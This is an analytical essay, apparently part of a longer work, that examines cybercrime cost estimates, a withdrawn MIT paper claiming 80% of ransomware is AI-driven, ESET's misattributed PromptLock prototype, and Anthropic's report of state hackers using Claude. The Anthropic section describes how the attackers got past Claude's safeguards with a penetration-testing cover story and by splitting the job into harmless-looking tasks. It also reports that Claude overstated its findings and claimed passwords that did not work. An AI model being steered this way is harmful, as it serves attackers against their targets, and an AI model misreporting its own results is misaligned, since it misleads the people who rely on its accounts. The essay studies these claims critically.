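"Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime" (2012) estimates criminals' revenue, direct and indirect losses, and defence costs separately for each type of crime. It marks which figures are doubtful and doesn't add them up, because others would quote the total without the caveats. The separate estimates show how far spending on defence can exceed criminals' revenue, which a single total would hide. The network of infected computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over $1 billion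 on preventing spam.

Most of the same researchers repeated the exercise seven years later in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2019). They found that about half of all property crime was now online, but the pattern of costs had barely changed. Tax and welfare fraud cost a typical citizen a few hundred dollars a year, payment fraud tens of dollars, and new kinds of computer crime tens of cents. Defence against the infrastructure behind payment fraud and the new computer crimes cost tens of dollars. Both papers recommend spending less on products such as antivirus software and more on catching criminals.

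The figures are not enough to support that advice. Losses may be low because the defences work, and nobody knows how high they would be without them. The 2012 estimates also include some guesswork. One of the largest, $10 billion a year for users cleaning up infected computers, draws on a consumer survey whose reliability Anderson and colleagues themselves call highly questionable. Their table has no entry for stolen business secrets, which accounted for McAfee's $1 trillion and most of Detica's £27 billion, so it cannot be used to show that those totals were too high. The table does let readers see which entries are weak and replace them.

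### A forecast of $40 billion

The best-known figure for AI-enabled fraud is a 2024 forecast by the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte that generative AI could enable fraud losses in the United States to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. In the same article, Deloitte advises banks to hire staff, develop software and work with outside technology providers.

According to a note at the end, Deloitte's staff scored each of the 26 types of fraud in the FBI's statistics for exposure to generative AI, then assumed a growth rate for each type in a conservative, a base and an aggressive scenario. The note includes neither the scores nor the rates. The estimate of AI's contribution therefore rests on the judgement of Deloitte's own specialists, and the $40 billion figure comes from their most pessimistic scenario. The base scenario gave $30 billion, as The Daily Hodl (2024)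 reported. The stated growth rate also doesn't match the $40 billion total. At 32% a year, $12.3 billion would grow to about $37 billion by 2027, and reaching $40 billion would take about 34%.

The starting figure, $12.3 billion, matters more. It is close to the total losses from all internet crime that Americans reported to the FBI in 2023, whether or not AI was involved. In an interview quoted by Equipment Finance News (2025), Satish Lalchand, who co-wrote the forecast, described the starting point as American fraud losses of $12.5 billion. Others have described the forecast's figures more narrowly. Quartz (2024) called the $40 billion "banking losses", although many of the victims are individuals and ordinary businesses. *Deepfake Scams Are Reshaping Financial Crime*, published by DuckDuckGoose, a company that sells deepfake detection, describes the $12.3 billion as "deepfake-enabled financial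 crime".

The forecast has so far been fairly accurate for total reported fraud. Steady growth from 2023 would have put 2025 losses at about $19 billion in the base scenario and $22 billion in the aggressive one. The actual figure was $20.9 billion, according to PPC Land, but complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only $893 million, or 4%. The FBI thinks this may be an underestimate, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and many victims cannot tell whether a swindler used AI. Still, total fraud losses could reach $40 billion without AI being the main reason.

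Organisations with nothing to sell also produce totals that depend on uncertain assumptions. The Consumer Federation of America estimated that Americans actually lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud (summarised in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. The federation therefore appears to have assumed that victims report AI-enabled fraud as rarely as other online crime, which may well be wrong.

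### Surveys of opinion

Other surveys measure impressions instead of losses. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 73% of respondents say AI-powered threats are already having a significant impact on their organisation. Darktrace sells AI-based security products, and an advertisement for them follows the results. In October and November 2025, Darktrace and a partner, AimPoint Group, conducted the online survey of 1,540 security managers and staff in 14 countries.

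Each person counts once, so no single exaggerated answer can distort this result. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, but Darktrace does not explain how it recruited respondents or how many people declined. Those most worried about AI may have been the most willing to take part.

It is also unclear what the 73% meant by a "significant impact", which could be a break-in, a month of extra work or a larger budget. A manager who bought new defences after reading about AI attacks could truthfully say yes without having faced one. Respondents who had been attacked would often have been guessing whether the attacker used AI, since a well-written fraudulent email looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. The result is reasonable evidence that many security staff are concerned about AI, but it does not show how many organisations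 AI-enabled attacks have harmed.

Security Informed describes an earlier Darktrace survey of just over 200 people in Britain that found almost the same figure, 71%. The two groups are too different for this to show that nothing had changed. Asking similar groups the same question over time would be more informative, and Darktrace has done this with preparedness. The share of respondents who felt inadequately prepared for AI-powered threats was 60% in 2024, 45% in 2025 and 46% in 2026. Confidence in preparedness apparently rose and then levelled off, but either better defences or greater familiarity could explain that.

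Companies with the same interest as Darktrace also back other surveys of security staff. The sponsors of CyberEdge's *2026 Cyberthreat Defense Report* (2026) include the security companies SentinelOne and HackerOne. Its press release, *Four in Five IT Security Pros Believe AI May Cost Them Their Jobs* (2026), also announces that AI-driven malware is on the rise. These surveys measure what respondents believe, so the headline finding is not a count of jobs lost.

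### When a rough total is better than none

People who use these figures have a reasonable defence. Governments and companies must set budgets whether or not good data exist, and without any estimate they may act as though the losses were zero. The true cost could also be higher than the estimates. NIST, the American standards agency, objects to estimates that assume cybercrime cannot cost more than car crashes or petty theft, because an online thief can reach victims anywhere without leaving home. *Running the numbers* (2025), from the security vendor Barracuda, accepts much of the criticism of cost estimates but maintains that the costs are massive and rising, whatever the exact numbers. It concedes that this alone does not help governments much in making policy.

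A rough total is more useful when its parts are shown separately, because a reader who distrusts one part can subtract it. For example, the UK government's *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024* reports £5.0 billion spent in anticipation of fraud, £8.0 billion in consequences and £1.4 billion in response.

Whether a rough total is good enough also depends on the decision. Suppose a measure costs $100 million a year and would prevent 1% of online fraud in the United States. It would save about $209 million if the FBI's total for 2025 is right and nearly $1.5 billion if the Consumer Federation's is. The measure is worth adopting in both cases, so the sevenfold difference between the totals doesn't affect the decision. If the measure would prevent only 1% of AI-enabled fraud, it would save $9 million on the FBI's figure and $63 million on the federation's, less than it costs in both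 cases. But a bank regulator who took Deloitte's $40 billion to be AI-enabled fraud would adopt the measure, expecting it to save $400 million.

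## AI and ransomware: a withdrawn statistic and a misidentified sample

Ransomware is malicious software that makes a victim's files unusable, usually by encrypting them, until the victim pays. Many attackers also steal the files and threaten to publish them. In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) stated that AI was driving 80% of ransomware attacks. It was a working paper, a draft that researchers circulate before formal review. Two of its four authors belonged to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school, and the other two worked for Safe Security, which sells software for assessing cyber risk. MIT took the paper down nearly seven months later, after security researchers complained that it offered no evidence for its main claim.

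### How eight groups became 80% of attacks

Siegel and colleagues counted 2,811 ransomware attacks and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" attackers. The attacks they list for eight criminal groups add up to exactly 2,272. So they decided which groups used AI, then counted every attack by those groups, whether or not they had found signs of AI in it.

The paper presents 2,811 as the total number of recorded ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. A later table gives yearly figures for ten "AI-associated" groups, and its 2024 column also adds up to exactly 2,811. The total therefore covers only those ten groups in 2024. It leaves out every other group, including Clop, which the paper elsewhere calls a strong example of AI-powered ransomware. The 539 attacks that the paper counts as not involving AI all came from Play and Medusa. But the later table classes both groups as AI-associated,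 and on that basis AI's share would be 100%.

The answer is different again if, as a chart caption states, the ten groups carried out almost 80% of all ransomware attacks. In that case, there were about 3,500 attacks in total, and the eight groups were responsible for about 65% of them.

The result also depends heavily on LockBit, the most active group, with 815 attacks. If the authors were wrong about LockBit but right about the other seven groups, AI's share would fall from 81% to 52%.

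### From a group to its attacks

Suppose the authors were right about all eight groups. The 80% figure still would not follow, any more than a shop's having a website means that it makes all its sales online. The correct sum multiplies each group's attacks by the share of them that used AI:

AI attacks = (group 1's attacks × its AI share) + (group 2's attacks × its AI share) + …

Siegel and colleagues in effect counted every attack by eight groups as an AI attack, and none by Play and Medusa. If each of the eight groups is known only to have used AI at least once, they could have carried out anywhere from 8 to 2,272 AI attacks, or 0.3% to 81% of all attacks. If they used AI in one attack out of ten, the share would be 8%.

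A ransomware group's use of AI is especially weak evidence that any particular attack used it, because in many of these groups a core team writes the software and rents it to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and share the proceeds. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, warns in *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors*, an advisory issued with the FBI and foreign partners, that LockBit attacks vary significantly because so many unconnected affiliates take part. Affiliates also move between groups. CISA (2024) noted that RansomHub, second on the list with 548 attacks, had recently attracted high-profile affiliates from other prominent operations. A criminal who used AI could therefore have worked for two of the eight groups in the same year, while most of the other affiliates of both had never used it. Siegel and colleagues cite both advisories.

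The paper's subtitle, *When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, makes an even stronger claim. If a criminal used a chatbot only to correct the grammar in a ransom note, the attack would involve AI but could hardly be called AI-driven.

### The evidence that the groups used AI

The authors cite one source for each of the eight groups. Four are CISA advisories, three come from security vendors (Darktrace, Halcyon and Check Point), and one comes from a website called AkiraDecryptor.

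| Group | Attacks counted | Source cited |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | CISA advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | CISA advisory |
| Akira | 314 | AkiraDecryptor article whose title forecasts AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | CISA advisory |
| Black Basta | 155 | CISA advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Darktrace post on how it detected and stopped the ransomware |
| DragonForce | 84 | Halcyon notice about an attack on one company |
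| FunkSec | 74 | Check Point report on FunkSec as AI-powered ransomware |

(The later table swaps the figures for ALPHV and Black Basta, which does not affect the sum.)

The paper relies on CISA advisories for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, or 75%. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont, the paper's best-known critic, objected that CISA never mentioned AI in them. Pivot to AI's *MIT releases, then quietly removes, nonsense AI cybersecurity paper* (2025) reproduces his objection. If Beaumont is right, the paper has evidence of AI use for at most the 565 attacks by the other four groups, or 20% of all attacks studied. The source for Akira is a forecast about 2025, which is not evidence that the group used AI in 2024. The titles of the Cactus and DragonForce sources refer to a defender's success and a single victim, respectively. The paper cites a specific report of AI use only for FunkSec, whose 74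 attacks are 2.6% of all attacks studied, and even that figure assumes that FunkSec used AI every time.

The true figure may be higher than 2.6%, because an advisory can omit AI that the attackers used. An investigator who examines an encrypted server may have no way of knowing whether the attacker drafted an email with a chatbot. Better evidence was available for at least one of the groups, Black Basta, whose internal chats were leaked. *Beyond the Hype*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, cites those chats in discussing how criminals use AI for particular steps in their work. RUSI describes most of the AI use that researchers have observed as mundane and finds little evidence that it has changed how extortionists operate.

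Elsewhere, the paper treats ordinary automation as AI. It describes WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 outbreaks, as AI-powered because they spread with little human help, but computer worms had done that since the 1980s. It also describes LockBit's software as using AI models to choose the best moment to encrypt files, often at night, at weekends or on holidays, though a criminal could pick those times without AI. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News pointed out that several of the groups in the paper had disbanded before 2023. The mistake doesn't affect the 80% figure, because the defunct groups are not among the eight, but it suggests that the authors applied the label "AI" very freely.

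Siegel and colleagues made a similar leap with phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. They write that AI-generated phishing emails have increased by more than 1,000% since 2022. Their source is a press release from SlashNext, which sells email security. The 1,265% increase in its title is for phishing emails in general since the launch of ChatGPT, but the researchers treated it as an increase in emails written by AI.

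Better evidence was scarce, and some vendors admit it. *LLMs & Ransomware*, by researchers at the security firm SentinelOne, calls the industry's understanding of how attackers use language models "severely limited". That understanding comes mostly from AI developers' periodic reports and, more rarely, from victims who find traces of a model's use. The researchers warn that it is easy to read too much into a few cases. This caution runs somewhat against SentinelOne's interest, since the firm sells protection against ransomware.

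Surveying victims avoids the jump from groups to attacks, but victims seldom know whether an attacker used AI. Darktrace's survey has this weakness, and so does the survey of security professionals behind the *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) from Proofpoint, which sells email security. In the report, 65% of ransomware victims "confirmed" that AI had made the attack more effective. To know that, they would also have needed to know how the attack would have gone without AI.

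### How the figure spread

The claim grew stronger as it was repeated. The body of the paper attributes 80.83% of attacks to criminals who use AI, while the summary states that AI "drives" 80% of attacks. Safe Security's *Emerging Threats in Cybersecurity*, a post on the company's website, claims that AI is automating over 80% of ransomware operations and even handling ransom negotiations with minimal human oversight. The post then promotes the company's risk platform and invites readers to schedule a demonstration.

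The MIT group also repeated the figure at its members-only conference in May 2025. According to MIT CAMS's *AI and Cybersecurity*, the group's summary of the event, its co-director Stuart Madnick told the audience that 80% of ransomware attacks were now AI-driven. Michael Siegel, the paper's lead author, moderated a panel that included his co-author Vidit Baxi, a co-founder of Safe Security.

Techzine recounts that MIT Sloan then publicised the research in an article on its website, and that news outlets picked it up from there. On 11 September 2025, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that 80.83% of the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic rested on comprehensive, real-world data. Çelebi (2025) reported the same day, in *MIT Sloan*, that 80% of attacks now relied on AI. TechRadar ran the headline *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by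 AI*; that 20% consisted of the attacks by Play and Medusa.

Other vendors could then cite a university. Expedient's *The AI Paradox* (2025), a marketing article from a cloud computing company, credits the "staggering" 80% figure to a recent MIT Sloan analysis. The article is dated 6 November 2025, after MIT had withdrawn the paper. Purdue University's name had given McAfee's trillion-dollar estimate the same kind of authority, although Purdue's researchers had left that estimate out of their report. The MIT researchers had put the 80% figure in their paper's title.

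### Objections and withdrawal

TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports the responses of the paper's two most prominent critics. Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and its findings almost complete nonsense. He wrote that he monitored many of the groups himself and that they did not use AI. Marcus Hutchins, known for stopping the WannaCry outbreak, said he burst out laughing at the title and laughed harder at the methodology. TechRadar and Techzine also report that Google's AI search summary contradicted the figure, but this adds little evidence because the summary may only repeat what critics had already put online.

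Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont's own evidence that people who respond to attacks, as he does, find that attackers mostly get in with stolen passwords or through devices that nobody has updated. This is good evidence that attackers did not need AI to break in, but weaker evidence that they did not use it, since responders seldom see how an attacker prepared. Beaumont went too far in declaring that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the security firm NCC Group was describing Jadepuffer, which uses AI to steal passwords, spread through a network and encrypt files without a person directing each step. However, attacks in 2026 cannot support a statistic about 2024.

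The critics also alleged a conflict of interest. The title page showed that two of the authors worked for Safe Security, but it was less obvious that Siegel advised the company. Safe Security's undated *Technical Advisory Board* page lists Siegel as a member but does not show when the role began. Beaumont said that several other MIT academics were also advisers and that the paper did not disclose these advisory roles. According to Techzine, observers noted that two MIT professors sat on Safe Security's board and that the company funded the collaboration. "Board" here probably means the advisory board, which does not run the company.

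The paper's recommendations overlap with Safe Security's products. The authors advise executives to adopt automated, AI-driven measurement of cyber risk, and they cite an article on the company's website about how it is transforming that field. None of this shows that anyone altered the figures to suit Safe Security, and readers could find the arithmetic errors without knowing about the ties. But a reviewer with no stake in the result might have asked how the authors knew that AI was involved in each attack.

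MIT Sloan replaced the paper with a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". It also revised Church's article on its website, which is now titled *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense* and has an editor's note saying that MIT has removed references to the working paper. The revised article still says that AI has transformed cyberattacks. Neither the editor's note nor the article explains what was wrong with the figure.

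Siegel told reporters that the authors were working as fast as possible on a new version. He said the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware attacks is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare now. The second point is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to have measured that use to two decimal places. The public list of publications in MIT CAMS's *CAMS Research Framework* includes papers from as late as August 2026 but no revised version, though the group shares some papers only with its members.

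Few of those who had repeated the claim corrected it. Pixel Envy noticed that the same TechRadar journalist wrote both the original story and the one about the withdrawal. The second story mentions that several outlets had cited the paper but omits that TechRadar was one of them. Sivesind's article still had no correction in July 2026, and Safe Security's post has none either.

### PromptLock

The other mistake concerned a single program. On 26 August 2025 ESET, a Slovak company that sells antivirus software, announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Its researchers had found the program on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can submit a suspicious file for many antivirus products to scan.

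Most malware arrives with its malicious code already written, but PromptLock contained instructions in everyday language that an AI model turned into working scripts while the program ran. According to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*, the model was one of OpenAI's open-weight models and ran locally, so OpenAI could not have seen the requests.

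ESET was right about how PromptLock worked, but security researchers at New York University had built it as a prototype for an academic paper on ransomware that writes its own code. They uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it, and nothing in the files identified it as research.

ESET's announcement described PromptLock as probably a proof of concept or unfinished work, and said the company had not seen it in any real attack. Those qualifications, which ran somewhat against ESET's interest, were lost when others repeated the story. Slashdot's summary said ESET believed it had discovered AI-powered ransomware "in the wild", a phrase that security researchers normally use only for malware that is attacking real victims.

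About a week after the announcement, the university researchers contacted ESET. The company updated its original article to acknowledge that the researchers' prototype closely resembled the samples ESET had found, but maintained that PromptLock was the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That claim is defensible if "AI-powered ransomware" means any ransomware that relies on calls to an AI model. But the headline had suggested a new criminal threat, and a laboratory prototype shows only that such a threat is possible.

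### Why one error lasted longer

Siegel and colleagues had no good grounds for labelling most of the attacks in their count as AI attacks, though all of the attacks may well have happened. ESET correctly identified the AI in PromptLock, but it did not know who had written the program and got its origin wrong.

ESET probably could not have avoided its error by examining the file more closely, because the file did not show where it came from. The correction depended on the university researchers recognising their own work in the news and having a reason to say so. If PromptLock had been made by criminals testing an idea or a security company preparing a demonstration, its makers might have kept quiet, and it might still be attributed to an unknown attacker. The speed of this correction is therefore a poor guide to how quickly similar errors will be corrected.

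Anyone with the MIT paper could have found the classification error on the day of publication by adding up eight numbers, but people had to doubt the figure before they would try. The figure stood from 10 April until about the start of November, probably in large part because few people had read the paper before September. The withdrawal came less than eight weeks after the news reports of 11 September. Still, an audience of security professionals had heard the figure in May, and journalists had the full paper when they repeated its headline.

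PromptLock also left more usable evidence than the ransomware paper did. Other researchers could study its code whoever had written it, and defenders could learn from it how similar malware might behave. The ransomware data are harder to reuse because Safe Security keeps the incidents in its Threat Center, part of the product it sells, and the paper gives only totals for each group. With the full list, outsiders could check whether LockBit really carried out 815 attacks in 2024. To find out how many of those attacks used AI, they would need evidence from the attacks themselves, and the authors do not report collecting any.

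## Anthropic's 2025 report of an AI-run espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies, and that Claude had done most of the work. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the full account, and a shorter blog post has the same title. Unlike Siegel and colleagues, who had to guess whether ransomware groups used AI, Anthropic could tell from its own records, because the attackers' instructions to Claude passed through its service. Hardly anyone else could see those records.

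### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and named it GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "generative threat group", its label for attackers who abuse AI). The group targeted about 30 large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. In the ten days after detecting the group, Anthropic banned the accounts it found, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

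The attackers built a software framework around Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. After a person chose a target, the framework split the job into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude. These copies used ordinary security-testing software to look for weaknesses, break in and sort the stolen data. The attackers told Claude that the work was a legitimate test of a client's defences. People reviewed Claude's findings and approved the next step at a few important points, such as before Claude exploited a weakness.

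Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It believed the campaign was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. In the blog post, Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group "with high confidence", while the full report states the attribution as fact.

### Who could check it

| Claim | Who had evidence | What Anthropic's report contained |
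|---|---|---|
| Attackers used Claude for hacking | Anthropic | A description of the method |
| Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work | Anthropic, for work done through Claude | The percentage and a sentence on its basis |
| There were about 30 targets | Anthropic, and any target with good enough logs | Their sectors |
| A handful of intrusions succeeded | Anthropic, the victims and any government they told | No names or exact number |
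| The attackers worked for the Chinese state | Anthropic, and perhaps intelligence agencies and firms that track Chinese hackers | No reasons |

The public could not check any of these claims because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. In a post quoted by The Stack, a security specialist who writes as djnn said that a threat report normally includes the internet addresses and domain names the attackers used, fingerprints of their files, the names of their tools, and advice for defenders. Anthropic's report had none of these details. Djnn argued that the main purpose of a threat report is to help other organisations find the same attack on their own networks, and concluded that Anthropic's report "smells like bullshit".

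If Anthropic had published indicators such as the addresses from which the attacks came, outsiders could have tested its claims about targets, intrusions and perhaps attribution. A bank could have searched its logs for the addresses, and a firm that tracks Chinese hackers could have compared them with addresses it already knew. The indicators would have revealed little about how much of the work Claude did, because a server receives much the same request whether a person, a simple script or an AI model sends it. Checking Claude's share would require access to Anthropic's records.

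Five weeks earlier, the security firm Volexity had reported with high confidence that another group, which other observers also link to China, was using language models. Unlike Anthropic, Volexity could not see the attackers' conversations with a model, so it inferred their use of AI from the speed and variety of the attacks and from decisions that made no sense. Readers had to trust that inference, but Volexity published indicators that let other organisations confirm the attacks had happened. Anthropic's readers could not check either the attack or the use of AI.

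### 80 to 90% of what

Anthropic has described the percentage in several ways. In the full report it is a share of "all tactical work", with people contributing 10 to 20% of "total effort". In the blog post it is a share of "the campaign". Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified to Congress about the case in December. In the official record, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he described the percentage as a share of the work that previously required humans when speaking, and as a share of the campaign's tasks in writing.

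These measures can give very different answers. Two examples in the full report make it possible to try some of them:

- In the first example, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. Measured by time, Claude's share is between 86% and 99%.
- In the second, Claude spends two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spends five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the time is again between 86% and 99%.
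- Measured by the number of steps listed, Claude's share is 14 out of 16 (88%) in the first example and 9 out of 11 (82%) in the second.

Only the count of steps falls between 80 and 90%, and Anthropic does not say that it counted steps. The count also depends on how finely the writer divides the work. Anthropic's first example has separate steps for scanning a network, listing its services and mapping it, but only one step for a person's review of everything Claude found.

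Claude's share of the work could also be measured by the labour it saved. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator, which would make its share 10 out of 11, or 91%. This figure depends on how many people Anthropic thinks the campaign would have needed without AI.

Anthropic says it based the figure on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns". Such records can show that nobody typed each request by hand, but they are less useful for showing whether Claude or the human-written framework chose the next step. Anthropic also concluded that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for people, because it took in far more data than it wrote. But a model that summarised long documents for a human reader would leave the same pattern.

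The larger difficulty is that Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and took a lot of human work (quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). A hypothetical example shows how much leaving out that work could inflate Claude's share. Suppose Claude spent four hours on each of 30 targets and a person spent ten minutes on each. Claude would have done 120 of 125 hours, or 96%. If three engineers had also each spent four 40-hour weeks building the framework, Claude's share would fall to 120 of 605 hours, or 20%. If the group used the same framework to attack 300 targets, Claude's share would rise to 69%.

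The figure in the full report covers only "tactical" work, which excludes the building work, so it may be right on its own terms. The blog post's version, "80-90% of the campaign", is much harder to defend. People may also have done tactical work that Anthropic could not see. Claude often exaggerated its findings, so the attackers had to check everything it claimed to have achieved. If they tested a stolen password on their own computers, that work would not appear in Anthropic's records.

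### The corrected request rate

Anthropic first wrote in its blog post that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. A day later, it changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and added a note at the bottom of the page explaining the correction. The first figure was too high by a factor of hundreds or more. At three requests per second, for example, 5,000 requests would take about 28 minutes.

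Anthropic still describes the speed as impossible for human hackers to match. A person typing could not match it, but a simple script can send several requests per second, so the corrected rate is evidence of automation, not of AI in particular.

The correction was quick and public, but the error had already spread. In SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, a commentary written within 24 hours of the announcement, Mike Bell of the security company Suzu Labs repeated the original request rate, which the commentary still includes. Bell reasoned that so many requests would have been expensive, and asked how the attackers had paid for them and avoided detection. Both questions are less pressing at the corrected rate of a few requests per second.

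### Doubts about how much Claude could do

Some critics thought Claude could not have done what Anthropic described. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users got flattery, refusals and nonsense (Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025)). Tentler misread the figure, which is Claude's share of the work, not its success rate. Claude could do 90% of the work and fail at most of it, and most of the attempted break-ins did fail. Bell put the success rate at roughly 10 to 17%, taking "a handful" to mean three to five of the 30 targets.

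Ars Technica asked whether human hackers would have succeeded more often. Nobody knows, because there is no similar campaign without AI to compare it with. But a low success rate may not matter much to the attackers. For example, one operator who breaks into four of 30 targets achieves more per person than a team of ten that breaks into eight.

Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, also doubted the 90% figure. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mitrokotsa described the operation as a hybrid in which people supervised the critical decisions, and suggested that existing scripts could have saved about as much work. Anthropic's own account supports the first point. The second was reasonable in 2025, when there were few public examples of AI carrying out a long series of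 attack steps. There are more now, including Jadepuffer, the ransomware that NCC Group described in July 2026. These examples make Anthropic's account more plausible, but they do not show what share of the work Claude did in September 2025.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had stepped in, or where the model had gone wrong. A sample of prompts and details of the failures would have answered some of these questions without naming any victims.

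### Ordinary tools

Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised MIT's ransomware paper, objected that the attackers used off-the-shelf techniques that security products could already detect. Anthropic agrees that the techniques were off-the-shelf. It reported that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security-testing tools, and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new ones.

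The disagreement is about whether this makes the case unimportant. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, called the attacks trivial but thought it was new for an AI to largely coordinate them itself. Anthropic argues that the case should be taken seriously because, if the tools are ordinary, more people can copy the method. Beaumont's argument is that existing defences should then stop many such attacks. Both can be right, in which case defenders would have much the same priorities as before but less time to act on them.

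### The attribution to China

Neither the report nor the blog post gives reasons for the attribution, but Anthropic's staff have given several. Within days of the announcement, Klein told CyberScoop that the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that the targets fitted the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Graham's written testimony added that they took lunch breaks at the usual time for China.

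The working hours are weak evidence. Several other places share China's time zone. The holiday narrows the possibilities, but private companies in China keep the same calendar as government offices. Attackers can also imitate a schedule. The overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published it. Klein said there was other evidence that he could not disclose. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that records the conduct of technology companies, notes that China's foreign ministry called the accusation baseless. The ministry would probably have said so even if the accusation were true, so the denial is weak evidence.

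Some observers wondered why Chinese spies would use an American model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, would have expected them to build something private, and suggested that they wanted Anthropic to catch them as a message to Washington. Graham said that American restrictions on chip exports had held back Chinese models, so the attackers had to use the best American one. Both explanations fit the known facts, but Graham's also supports a policy that Anthropic wants. In the same testimony, he urged Congress to keep the restrictions. The restrictions protect American security if he is right, but they hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors either way.

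### What Anthropic stood to gain

Near the end of the report, Anthropic asks why it should continue to release models that can do such harm, and answers that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". It advises security teams to try AI for tasks such as detecting threats and responding to attacks, and says its own investigators used Claude extensively on this case. The advice may well be good, but Anthropic sells the product it is recommending. A consultant who goes by Kostas T called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", complaining that Anthropic had spent the whole report showing what its AI could do for attackers without giving defenders a single indicator.

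Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. The report does not support this charge, since it does not mention open-source models and its recommendations are better safeguards, more information sharing and wider use of AI in defence. LeCun had a commercial interest too, because Meta had released open-weight models that compete with Claude.

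Parts of the report run against Anthropic's interest. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by using a cover story and splitting up the work. According to Graham, Anthropic detected them within two weeks of their first confirmed attack, which still left them time to break into several organisations. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that a request to look for weaknesses should have raised an alarm immediately. Such requests are hard to flag because security professionals also make them for legitimate reasons.

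Admitting that Claude was misused hurts Anthropic's image, but it also implies that state hackers consider Claude useful, which offsets some of the harm. Graham said they probably chose it for its advanced coding abilities. The admission that Claude invented results is more convincing evidence of candor. According to the report, Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. This makes the product look unreliable and weakens the headline claim of autonomy, so a company that cared only about publicity would probably have left it out.

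### Reasons for publishing so little

Anthropic's main reply to the complaint about indicators was that it had shared them privately. Klein said Anthropic had shared them with technology firms, research laboratories and other organisations with which it has information-sharing agreements, and did not want to release them publicly. Graham said the recipients included other leading AI developers. Private sharing can protect the recipients and their customers, but it does not help a hospital or small company without such an agreement. It also does not let the public verify the report unless a recipient announces what it found, and none appears to have done so.

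Publishing details can also help attackers. If they learn which pattern of requests gave them away, they can avoid it next time. This is a good reason for Anthropic not to disclose how it detects misuse, but a weaker reason to withhold the addresses the attacks came from, because by November the group had known for weeks that it had lost its accounts. Security firms face the same risk and regularly publish such addresses. Anthropic may have had little worth publishing, since file fingerprints of common open-source tools would match many innocent users, and the attackers used a network that hid their location. But the indicators it collected evidently had some value, because Graham said they could help partners identify similar campaigns.

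Forrester defends Anthropic on different grounds. It argues that critics are wrong to expect an AI developer's reports to match those of the world's top security vendors, and that security teams who dismiss such reports as hype will be less prepared. Harsh criticism could also discourage companies from disclosing anything. This is a fair defence of publishing an incomplete account of how attackers misused Claude, but it does not excuse accusing a government of espionage without giving reasons.

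### Congress and the missing confirmation

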